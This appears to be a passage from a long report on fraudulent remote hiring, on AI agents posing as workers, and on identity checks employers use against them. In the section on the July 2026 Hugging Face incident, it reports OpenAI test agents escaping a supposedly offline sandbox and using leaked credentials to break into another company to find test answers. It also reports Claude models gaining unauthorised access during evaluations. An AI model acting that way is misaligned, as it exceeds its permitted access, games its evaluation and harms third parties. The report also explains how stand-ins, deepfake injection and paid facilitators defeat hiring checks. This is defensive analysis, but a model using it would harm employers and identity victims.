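An agent could still afford human help. The average placement in the big court cases brought in around $50,000. At the Wang rate of 14 percent, facilitators would take $7,000 of that. Paying a stand-in $60 an hour for all the interviews needed to get one offer would cost about $8,500, and running a strong model for four months at $4,500 a month would cost $18,000. These costs total $33,500, leaving $16,500. This assumes that the agent wins offers as often as the operatives in the Nisos cell did, and that helpers charge it no more than they charge a crew.

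Getting the wages from the helper would be harder than paying the helper's fee. The salary goes to the facilitator's account first, and the facilitator can keep it. Chapman passed nearly all of it on, but she was dealing with an organisation that sent her steady business, and Kejia Wang had met the people he worked for in person. Crews have also made threats in person, though so far mainly against employers. An agent could stop using a dishonest helper, but it would probably lose the job as well as the wages, since the helper also has the laptop and the contract may be in the helper's name. RentAHuman holds a client's payment until the worker finishes the task, but this doesn't prevent a worker who receives the client's salary from keeping it.

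An agent that belongs to a crew can rely on the crew's contacts and threats, but one acting alone would need to find a reliable stranger and offer them enough future income that cheating the agent wouldn't be worth it. That seems a bigger obstacle than the price, and it supports the tool view.

### Whether prosecution would deter an agent's helpers

Facilitators now face penalties far larger than their pay. CyberScoop's *Trio sentenced for facilitating North Korean IT worker scheme from their homes* reports that Travis received a year in prison and an order to forfeit about $193,000. Salazar and Phagnasay each received three years of probation and a $2,000 fine. The court also ordered Salazar to forfeit about $410,000 and Phagnasay nearly $682,000, almost 200 times what he had earned.

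When Chapman was sentenced, a senior Justice Department official told anyone tempted by similar schemes to "take heed", according to the IRS. Anyone who weighed the rewards against the penalties would stay away, provided they had heard of these cases and expected to get caught. It is hard to tell how many people these cases have deterred. The FBI was still describing operatives' wider use of facilitators in October 2026, which suggests that crews can replace those who are caught.

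A helper who does not know that the client is an AI agent may still know enough to fear prosecution. Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved (Fortune, 2025), but she was still sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. She had pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, identity theft and money laundering conspiracy, and none of these crimes depends on who the client is. Someone who attends an interview under another person's name knows that they are deceiving the employer, so the threat of prison should deter them about as well whether their instructions come from North Korea or from an AI agent.

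It would not work on people whose part looks innocent. The Justice Department says the existing schemes already use "witting and unwitting third parties". Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, so a person who honestly believes they are looking after a travelling colleague's computer has little reason to think a fraud sentence applies to them. The people who phoned the library for RentAHuman's client had even less reason to think so. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a client could split the work of maintaining a false identity among people who have never heard of each other.

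The main helper roles can look only so innocent. Someone has to keep a laptop in one place for months, often beside other companies' laptops, and the owner of a bank account sees wages arrive for a job they do not do. At least one helper in a long placement would probably suspect something, and that person may be the best source of a tip to the employer or the police. An agent that recruits many strangers for small tasks gives more people the chance to become suspicious.

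Warnings would do more than long prison sentences to reach helpers who don't know what they are part of. RentAHuman labelled 300 of its 303 tasks as coming from humans, including all 99 that were posted through software, so workers could not reliably tell who or what had hired them. Mehta and Deshkumar want such sites to show whether a task came through software and to warn workers about the riskier kinds of task. This would help people who would refuse the job if they understood it, but it would not stop those who need the money and prefer not to ask.

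Punishing the agent itself is harder. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law could influence an agent's behaviour by threatening the money and computing power it needs for its goals. Their plan depends on the agent keeping those assets in a registered company, which an agent working under a stolen name would have good reason to avoid. If a criminal or a careless user started the agent, investigators might still trace that person through payments for the model or the servers. If nobody started it, the facilitator could be the only person to prosecute.

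Arresting the facilitator would still do the agent a lot of damage. In October 2024, investigators in the Wang case searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote access devices. An AI agent can rent a new server within minutes, but if it loses its facilitator, it may lose the identity, the bank account and the laptop on the same day. It would then have to find another person willing to take the risk before it could apply for its next job.

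## Whether an AI agent would need to be hired at all

An AI agent can get an employee's level of access without being hired. A company can openly give an agent an account, an employee can connect an agent to a work account, and a supplier can build one into software the company already uses. An agent can also break in. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company without any person telling them to. Anyone who only wants access can usually get it faster in one of these ways than by applying for jobs under a false name, although only a job would also pay a salary.

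### Four ways in without a job application

| Route | Who vouches for the agent | What it logs in with | Who checks its identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation deploys it | The team that installs it | Its own account or key, or a shared one | The team knows which product it chose |
| An employee connects it | The employee | The employee's permissions | Often nobody |
| A supplier's product contains it | The supplier, and whoever approved the purchase | The product's standing connection to the customer | The buyer may vet the supplier, but not each agent |
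| It breaks in | Nobody | Stolen or leaked credentials | The login system checks the credentials, not who is using them |

Companies often give the agents they deploy access to sensitive data, critical business applications and security tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. These agents don't go through the identity checks used in hiring, such as comparing a person with a passport photograph. Such checks would have little point because the company knows what it has installed.

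When an employee connects an AI agent to their work accounts, the agent often inherits their permissions, and the company's logs may then show only the employee's name. The agent gets this access because the employee passed an identity check when they were hired. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong similarly lent his identity to North Korean workers, but he knew he was deceiving his employers, while someone who connects an assistant to their work email usually means no harm.

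A customer may not know that a supplier's product contains an agent. The supplier can add one in an update long after the customer approved the purchase, and the agent can then use whatever connection the product already had.

Strictly speaking, an agent that breaks in is an intruder, not an insider, because nobody gave it access. But with a valid login, it can do whatever the login's owner can.

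### How many organisations have agents inside

Official surveys show fairly well how many businesses use AI, but they count all AI, including chatbots and image generators that have no access to internal systems. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of US businesses using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from 12 percent in late 2023. Results depend heavily on who is surveyed. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which 78 percent of US firms reported using at least one AI technology.

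The number of businesses that have given an agent a login must be lower than the number that use AI, but these surveys do not show by how much. Only 10 percent of UK businesses that use AI told the ONS that they use it extensively.

Half of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 report on data breaches were using AI agents to hunt for threats, according to TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* (2026). An agent can hardly do that without access to internal records. But IBM sells security products, and organisations that have just had a breach may be unusually keen to buy them, so the figure for all organisations is probably lower.

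None of these figures measures how many organisations keep a list of their agents, but there are signs that many would struggle to make one. The ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how widely their staff used AI. It also found that 55 percent of employees used AI, compared with 35 percent of businesses. These percentages are not directly comparable, since large businesses use AI more and employ more people, and the employee figure includes use for education. But even among businesses with 250 or more employees, only 49 percent reported using AI. Some of the gap probably comes from employees using tools that their employers don't know about or don't count.

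Security measures have not kept up either. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026) found that only 24 percent of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had measures to manage its security risks. The survey ran from August to December 2025, so some of the others may have introduced measures since.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Staff used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack within hours. They could not tell which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a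 commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, mainly one it had never released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were taking a difficult cybersecurity test, with reduced safeguards and supposedly without internet access. The agents got online, exchanged messages through a shared internal service and searched other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

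On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials exposed on the public internet, all belonging to existing Hugging Face users. By 12 July the agents had used these and several software flaws to gain administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. By comparison, an operative in the Nisos cell needed about 11 weeks of applications and interviews to get one job offer, and still had to get through onboarding.

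OpenAI says no human directed these actions. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had given them, not to gain money or freedom. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Some agents refused to take part. The intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores, because many already had the correct answer and OpenAI's grading did not check how they had got it.

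This is strong evidence for the open-access view. Agents that no one had told to break in got insider-level access without a résumé or a facilitator. Like operatives using stolen identities, they used logins that belonged to real people.

The incident is weaker evidence about the agents that companies normally buy. OpenAI later found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That reduction would not apply if a criminal ran a model without safeguards.

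Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, but other victims have been slower. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Two of the three organisations had not detected the access before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was also slow to understand the activity on its own network. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and going online, but the company did not uncover the full activity until an alert on 19 July.

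### Entry through a supplier's software

In October 2026 the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). People chose the target and ran the agents under a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers for finding security flaws. The agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

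Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or users' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

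Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. They then turned to commercial tools that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Those tools could be useful to an AI agent even if they contained none themselves, because Anthropic had already connected them to its data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He called such connections a widespread problem but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

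Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. An operative who had been hired would probably have kept access longer, though perhaps not to salaries and other people's job offers.

In at least one case, breaking in also succeeded more often per attempt than applying for jobs. Yildirim describes a hacker who used AI agents against more than 1,200 business websites and got into more than 100 of them, about one in twelve. The Nisos cell got one offer from about 2,200 applications. A company's website usually gives an attacker far less than an engineer's account does, but an attacker with that success rate can tolerate many break-ins that yield little.

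### Proposals for identifying agents

If agents can get access in so many ways, companies need to know which agents they are dealing with and who is responsible for them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which would link an agent or its actions to a person or company whose identity has been verified, much as a licence plate connects a car to its owner. They also propose certification, which would confirm facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval. An agent ID would hold this information in a form that other people's software could read.

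The ID would belong to one running copy of an agent, working for one user, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when the law required, while everyone else would learn only that a real person was responsible.

Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean the link between an AI's actions and a human, and compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They also want "thick" identity, which would distinguish one AI agent from another so that the law could penalise the right one. The Hugging Face incident shows how hard that could be. Agents from separate test runs shared discoveries, divided the work and adopted one another's goals, while others that saw the same messages declined to join in. A rule that treated all copies of the model as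 one agent would also blame those that refused.

"Know Your Agent" checks would take place when a business accepts an agent as a customer or partner. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that an agent cannot immediately start trading in regulated finance, because institutions must first open an account, screen the customer and settle who is liable. It can do so more easily in decentralised finance, where software can control an address on a public blockchain and trade from it directly. The strength of a Know Your Agent rule therefore depends on an institution being able to refuse the agent.

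Common standards are still at an early stage. Google has released Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different suppliers find one another and coordinate, and other developers are building blockchain registries for agents' identities and reputations. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* concludes that these pieces do not yet form a coherent system. Several national bodies and regulators also jointly published guidance on AI agents and cyber security in May 2026, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026).

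Registration could be voluntary or compulsory. Chan and colleagues warn that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, so the first companies to adopt them would gain little. Arbel and colleagues, who propose registered AI companies, expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss legal mandates.

All of these proposals identify only agents that declare themselves or whose owners declare them, so they would miss an agent posing as a remote engineer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used the logins of existing users, so even a perfect register of agents would not have shown that agents were using those accounts. Making registration a legal requirement would not change this, because someone already committing identity fraud is unlikely to comply.

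### Whether honest registration would expose the rest

Supporters of registration can reply that it would still help expose agents that hide, because most honest agents would register if it were easy, and the undeclared ones would stand out. Chan and colleagues compare this with web browsers, which warn users about sites without a secure connection. An agent without the right certificate could trigger a similar warning.

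The comparison works well for obviously automated traffic but less well for an agent that passes as a person, because people would not have agent IDs either. A missing ID would be suspicious only if people had to carry credentials proving they are human, or if the company had some other way to recognise automated behaviour.

An invented example shows how much registration could add to such monitoring. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, of which 899 belong to people, 100 to agents that the company deployed, and one to an agent posing as an engineer. Its monitoring flags 90 percent of agents and 1 percent of people, which produces about 100 alerts, at most one of them for the impostor. If the company has registered its own 100 agents, it can set aside their 90 alerts. That leaves about ten, probably including the impostor's, which the security team could reasonably investigate.

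Suppose that 200 of the employees also run unregistered agents through their own accounts. The monitoring would flag about 180 of these accounts, and the impostor's would be one of about 190 flagged, even though the company has registered its own agents. The reply therefore depends on registering the agents that employees connect, which are probably the hardest to register. An employee who expects a long form or a ban won't disclose an agent, so it matters that registration is quick and that disclosure isn't penalized.

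The 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic. Hugging Face could recognise its intruder as an AI partly because the intruder carried out thousands of actions across many short-lived machines. An agent holding one job would have much less reason to act like that, and its operator would have a strong reason to make it work at a human pace. Registration would reduce false alarms, but it would not change how a well-disguised agent behaves.

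Registration might do more by reducing the incentive to lie. Octavius Fabrius, an agent that openly applied for 278 jobs, got almost no response. If businesses could easily contract with registered agents, an agent told to earn money would have an honest way to do it. An agent that invented an identity only because a form required one would no longer have to.

Selling an agent openly would not satisfy a criminal crew, because the agent would have to compete on price with other software. Competition should push its price towards the cost of running it, perhaps $4,500 a month, while Nike was paying an operative about $15,000 a month. A crew that passes the agent off as a person could keep much of the difference, even after paying its helpers, as long as employers pay people far more than software for similar work.

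### When a false hire would still be the better route

Getting hired fraudulently is the obvious choice for someone who wants wages, since an agent that breaks in has to steal something and find a buyer. If agents could break in more easily, that would not give crews that live on salaries a reason to stop applying for jobs.

Strict rules for AI agents could make a human identity more valuable. If a defence contractor bans outside agents from its technical files, a new employee could still secretly use an agent to access them. To prevent this, the contractor would have to apply the same limits to people's accounts.

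A job can also provide longer access than a break-in. After the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. An employee's account usually survives a software update, and the company expects it to be used every day. An employee can ask colleagues what a file means, attend the meeting where they discuss it and request more access for a plausible reason. Someone who breaks in can read the company's messages but cannot safely reply to them. This makes a job more attractive for long-term espionage than for a quick theft.

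For most other purposes, an agent or its operator would do better to avoid the hiring process. Someone who wants one set of files can look for a leaked login, a supplier with weak security, or an agent that already has access, and can try all three at once. The main exception is a group that already has facilitators and stolen identities, because adding an agent to its placements would require little extra.

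## Identity checks before hiring and at onboarding

Employers verify applicants' identities (identity proofing) with document scans, video, phone calls and, less often, in-person meetings. Several of these checks would stop an AI agent that had no human help. They work less well against an agent with a paid human stand-in, and they cannot catch someone who applies honestly and later hands the job to an agent.

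### NIST's three levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its rules for identity proofing in July 2025. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025; SP 800-63-4) cover the online services of federal agencies. Private employers do not have to follow them but can use them to judge their own identity checks or the checks they buy from vendors.

Identity proofing starts with evidence, such as a driving licence. The proofing service confirms that the document is genuine and that its details match a reliable record. It then confirms that the document belongs to the applicant, often by comparing faces. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets three identity assurance levels (IALs), which differ in how much of this checking a service must do.

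| Level | Evidence | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, of at least "fair" quality | Remotely or in person |
| IAL2 | One "strong" and one "fair" piece, two "strong" pieces, or one "superior" piece | Remotely or in person |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the service keeps | In person, or at a supervised kiosk |

Evidence counts as superior if a computer can check the issuer's digital signature on it, as it can with the chip in a modern passport. A company that never meets its staff can reach IAL2 at best. Even IAL2 does not always require anyone to look at the applicant's face, because a service can instead mail a code to an address in official records and ask the applicant to type it in.

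### Documents and faces

Document-checking software examines a photograph of a card for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with those in the barcode. A genuine card shows that a government issued it to somebody, but not who is holding it, so this check would not detect someone like Alexander Paul Travis, the soldier who lent his identity to IT workers abroad.

The software also misses many forgeries. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven products on Maryland and California ID cards and on fakes supplied with help from its investigators. Only two met the department's limit on the share of fakes accepted, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected more than 97 percent of genuine cards and still accepted over 10 percent of the fakes. The best performer appears to be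 the product in Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, which the vendor says accepted 0.88 percent of fakes and rejected 3.15 percent of genuine cards. An employer's protection therefore depends heavily on which product it buys.

Publicly available detectors do not reliably distinguish identity cards made using AI from genuine ones. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, printed 140 artificial identity cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They tested nine AI models on these photographs and 136 photographs of genuine cards. At their default settings, the models accepted between 24 and 37 percent of the fakes. When the researchers tightened the settings until only 1 percent of fakes got through, every model rejected more than 70 percent of the genuine cards. These were research systems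 and general-purpose models, some no longer current, and a specialised commercial product may do better.

Reading a passport's chip avoids the problem because a forger cannot produce the government's digital signature. But many people have no passport, and a stolen or borrowed passport still has a genuine chip.

The service then compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the document. NIST allows the software to match a stranger at most once in 10,000 attempts and to reject the rightful owner at most once in 100. Homeland Security found this the most reliable part of remote proofing, and 10 of the 16 products it tested met all its minimum standards. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, false matches on the median product were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the card's owner.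 Only seven products had an acceptable error rate against such impostors, which is the relevant test for schemes that send look-alikes. Still, one of the better vendors reports 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000.

### Liveness checks and synthetic video

Face matching is only useful if the face belongs to a living person who is present at the time, which is what a liveness check tests. Passive checks analyse the picture, while active checks require the person to do something, such as turn their head. In a presentation attack, an impostor holds up a photograph or wears a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor sends synthetic video to the checking software in place of the camera's picture. An AI agent has no face to put in front of a camera, so it would have to use injection.

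Homeland Security tested 18 liveness products against presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only three of the six active products and one of the 12 passive ones kept accepted attacks within the department's limit. The passive product that met the limit accepted 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. But a product that detects masks may still accept injected video.

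NIST warns that all types of remote identity proofing are vulnerable to injection attacks. It requires services to check for virtual cameras, which are programs that pass video off as a camera's output, and to analyse what they receive for signs of manipulation. Staff who conduct live checks must also ask the person to make random movements. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added injection attacks to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Employers can ask vendors for that certification, but it does not protect video interviews held outside the certified service.

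Software that looks for deepfakes does much worse outside the laboratory. Researchers usually score it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing scores 50 percent. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images meant to imitate real conditions, and fewer than half had an AUC above 60 percent. Compressing the images could make the results significantly worse, so detectors may also struggle on video calls, which compress the picture heavily. Commercial detectors are probably better than free ones, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes that had circulated on social media in which none reached 90 percent accuracy.

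People are not good at spotting synthetic video either. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 clips of people speaking to a camera or an audience and mixed them with 271 real ones. Viewers recognised 52.6 percent of the synthetic clips and wrongly doubted 24 percent of the real ones. The best of nine automated detectors scored an AUC of 69.7 percent, although all nine had scored above 75 percent on an older set of fakes.

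An interviewer has a better chance of spotting a fake than these viewers, who saw five seconds of silent video. The fastest of the three freely available generators in the study also took about three minutes to make each clip on a data-centre chip, which is far too slow for a conversation. The result is more worrying for employers that accept recorded interview answers, because an agent could take as long as it needed to prepare the video.

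Asking a candidate to move during a live check helps expose a face swap, but some movements help more than others. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded six volunteers in 108 sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with a face swapped live by one of two programs. A detector separated swapped from genuine faces with an AUC of 87.8 percent while the volunteers held still. When they made a series of random movements, the AUC rose to 98.8 percent.

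Covering part of the face did not help against one of the programs, which the researchers had set up to handle objects in front of the face. The AUC fell from 91 percent when the volunteer held still to 84 percent when part of the face was covered. This counts against relying on the FBI's advice to have candidates wave a hand in front of their face. Turning the head gave better results, though the study was too small to rank the gestures reliably. Swapped faces also took a median of one second longer to complete the requested movements, and the delay was clearest when the face was covered. An employer might therefore keep the hand wave but also time the response.

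The full system accepted two of the 72 false sessions and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones. A person was behind every swapped face, so the study did not test an agent that had to generate the movements itself. The system would accept a stand-in who used their own face.

### References, addresses and bank accounts

The FBI advises employers to confirm previous jobs and education directly with the companies and universities. If employers find the phone numbers themselves, one false persona cannot easily vouch for another. These checks catch an invented career, but an applicant with a stolen identity may be using the real person's work history, which would pass. A former manager who remembers the person's face is therefore much more useful than a personnel department that confirms dates. It was a contact of this kind who recognised that Losowsky had interviewed an impostor.

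The age of an applicant's accounts is another clue. NIST recommends checking how long a phone number or email address has existed without major changes. The job-seeking agent Octavius Fabrius opened its email account just before it began applying, which an employer could have noticed. Honest people also change their phone numbers, so a new one is only a reason to ask more questions.

A posted letter is a useful identity check. Under NIST's rules, a service must notify the applicant after a successful check, preferably by post at IAL2, and explain how to dispute it. If the service takes the address from official records rather than the application, the letter should reach the victim of a stolen identity. NIST accepts that relatives can intercept post and that fraudsters can have it forwarded. The letter also doesn't help when someone has lent their identity, because they would ignore it.

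Employers can also check that the name on the bank account matches the name on the contract. One method is to send a few cents to an account that the bank or another reliable source has confirmed as the applicant's, and ask the applicant what amount arrived. Christina Chapman received operatives' wages in her own accounts, so a name check could have exposed many of them. The FBI also suggests comparing payment details across all employees and watching for people who keep changing banks. These checks would be a serious obstacle for an AI agent without an accomplice. However, a name check would miss a facilitator who works under their own name, and it might wrongly flag a recently married employee whose account is still in their old name.

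### Meeting in person and handing over the laptop

An AI agent working alone has nobody to send to an in-person meeting, so requiring one is the most reliable way to stop it. The FBI recommends conducting drug tests or fingerprinting in person where possible. At NIST's Identity Assurance Level 3 (IAL3), a trained staff member must watch the whole procedure, either in the same room or through a kiosk, and confirm that the fingerprint or photograph comes from the applicant.

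These checks show only that someone with suitable papers attended the meeting. Operatives have sent look-alikes to such appointments, and a person who has lent their own identity can attend as themselves. The meeting is more useful if the employer can later confirm that it is still dealing with the same person. NIST calls for services to keep the biometric sample partly for this purpose, and the FBI suggests saving images from video calls to compare with the person who appears at later meetings.

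If the same face must appear at the interview, the meeting, the laptop handover and the weekly team call, a crew needs one stand-in for the whole placement rather than a different helper each time. At $60 an hour and eight hours of meetings a week, that person would cost about $8,200 over four months, roughly half the profit an agent with paid helpers might otherwise make on an average placement. The stand-in would also have more time to make a mistake or change their mind.

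Delivering the laptop gives the employer another chance to check the new hire's identity. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) suggest delivering it only to a verified address and requiring photo identification, or having a colleague hand it over. The FBI advises sending equipment only to the address on the employee's identity documents, and asking for further proof if the employee wants it sent elsewhere. It also tells employers not to give access to any system until the background check is complete.

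If an employer sends the laptop only to the address on the new hire's identity card, a stolen identity is harder to use, because the address on a genuine card is often the victim's home. But a facilitator could present a forged card with a different address, or could be the person hired and sign for the laptop under their real name. Whoever collects the laptop can also take it to a laptop farm the same day.

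### Credentials that prove someone is human

Most of these checks require applicants to reveal who they are, which a proof-of-human credential is designed to avoid. An issuer checks once that somebody is a real person who does not already have a credential, and puts a secret key on their phone. When a website requires proof, the phone uses the key to show that it holds a valid credential, without giving the owner's name. The website can still detect when a credential has already been used there, so one person cannot open hundreds of accounts.

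World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, issues a credential to people after a device called the Orb photographs their face and irises. In October 2026 it launched a service for Zoom's business customers that lets people on a call prove they are not deepfakes. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World also offers to put Orbs in clients' offices. One of the first firms to sign up had bought World's currency, as had the cryptocurrency arm of another, so their signing up is weak evidence that the service works. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes related tools for banks, including a way to verify AI agents.

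The main weakness is that a credential's owner can let someone or something else use it. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system based on official identity data in a digital wallet, and accepts that people will hand verified accounts to AI agents. The system limits the damage by giving each person a fixed number of identities per website in each period, so an agent can use the identities of the person behind it but cannot create more. Crews could still rent credentials from other people, and the paper notes that a marketplace already offers a median of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud.

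An employer eventually needs a new hire's name for tax and payroll, so an anonymous credential cannot replace the other checks. It might be most useful on job sites. If each person could have only one account, a crew would have to find a willing human for every extra persona, and bulk applications would cost more. An employer could not tell from the credential whether its owner was doing the work.

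### Warning signs that an agent would still show

The alert that the FBI published with ten other governments on July 31, 2026 gives online job platforms and employers separate lists of warning signs. The signs describe North Korean operatives, and some would be much less useful against an AI agent.

Language errors would disappear as a warning sign if an AI agent did the writing. The alert lists unnatural expressions that look like poor machine translation, but adds that operatives may use language models to write convincing profiles and messages. Signs that several people share an account would also fade if one agent handled all the conversations.

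An agent would still need somebody's bank account to get paid, and the name on the account may not match the name on the profile. The agent may ask for cryptocurrency instead. Its account details could change often if banks closed accounts or helpers dropped out. Platforms might also find the same identity document used for several profiles, since genuine identities are harder to obtain than profiles. An agent would have strong reasons to refuse video calls, and if it accepted one, the picture might look artificial.

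Very long working hours could become more obvious with AI agents. The alert tells platforms to look for accounts that stay logged in unusually long or record unnaturally high total hours. An agent does not get tired and could work for several clients through the night. It could also charge less than the market rate, another warning sign in the alert, because running it costs less than an engineer's salary.

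An AI agent's operator could easily hide unusual hours and unusual pay requests by having the agent log out in the evening and ask for a normal wage. Signs that depend on a bank account or a genuine document are harder to hide, so employers should give them more weight. Some signs are visible only to platforms. An employer cannot see that ten accounts at other companies use the same internet address, so it depends on the platform to check and to act on what it finds.

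The governments advise suspicion when several signs appear together, but they give no error rates for any of them. The signs also come from operatives who were detected, and undetected operatives may have shown fewer of them.

### The checks in each of the four cases

| Check | Assisted impostor | Secret delegation | Agent with paid helpers | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document inspection | Catches some forgeries, not borrowed cards | Passes | Catches some forgeries, not a helper's own card | Catches some forgeries |
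| Face match | A look-alike may pass; an identity lender will | Passes | A look-alike may pass; an identity lender will | A synthetic copy of the face may pass |
| Liveness and injection checks | Catch many swapped faces, not stand-ins | Passes | A helper on camera passes | Probably a serious obstacle, but untested |
| References and work history | Catch invented careers | Passes | Catch invented careers | Catch invented careers |
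| Bank account name | Catches accounts in another name | Passes | A helper hired under their own name passes | Stops it unless it controls a matching account |
| Meeting in person | A stand-in may pass | Passes | A paid stand-in may pass | Stops it |
| Laptop against identification | Catches some facilitators | Passes | A helper hired under their own name passes | Stops it |
| Proof-of-human credential | Limits the number of personas | Passes | A helper can lend one | Stops it unless it gets hold of one |

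Identity checks work best against an AI agent with no human help, which is the scenario with the least evidence of having occurred. An agent can get past nearly all of them with the help of one person who uses their own name. An employer worried about paid helpers should therefore focus on confirming that the person it met is the one who attends meetings and can explain the work.

Secret delegation always passes identity checks because the applicant has not lied about who they are. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists seven threats to identity proofing, from forged evidence to injected video, but none covers a genuine applicant who later lets somebody else do the work. The document does not treat AI as a separate threat because NIST's rules concern what an attacker does, not which tools they use. That is sensible for forged cards and false video, but an employer that wants to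 prevent secret delegation has to say in the contract whether staff may use agents, and then check how staff use their accounts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When few applicants are fraudulent, even a fairly accurate identity check can flag more honest people than fraudulent ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a company's remote jobs and 1 percent of them, or 100, are fraudulent. A check that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent applicants and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 honest ones would flag 90 fraudulent applicants and 198 honest ones. Only 31 percent of the people flagged would be fraudulent.

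The share varies widely with the circumstances. The third row below uses the error rates from the study by Firc and colleagues. The last row adds a second check, independent and equally accurate, for the 288 people the first flagged.

| Situation | False applicants flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Same check, 10% of applicants false | 900 | 180 | 83% |
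| Error rates of the face-swap study, 1% false | 97 | about 1,100 | 8% |
| Second check on the 288 people flagged | 81 | 4 | 95% |

Rejecting only applicants who fail both checks spares nearly all the honest ones, but it lets 19 of the 100 false ones through instead of 10. These figures assume that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. A dark room or a cheap camera can spoil both a face match and a liveness check, so repeating the video check in better conditions is less informative than phoning a former employer.

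Nobody knows what share of applicants are fraudulent, and it probably varies widely. The share may be far above 1 percent for a well-paid remote developer job on a public job board, and almost zero for a job filled through colleagues' recommendations. The same flag is therefore a stronger reason for suspicion in the first case, but it isn't a good enough reason to reject someone without another look in either case.

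### What the checks cost honest applicants

Real products reject many more honest people than the 2 percent in the example. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products with 3,991 people, who photographed themselves and their identity cards on their own phones. Four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of attempts, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. The products may have improved since the study ended in April 2024, but NIST's current limits allow a service to reject 10 percent of genuine documents and 1 percent of genuine faces. A service at both limits could turn away about 11 percent of honest applicants before it ran a liveness check.

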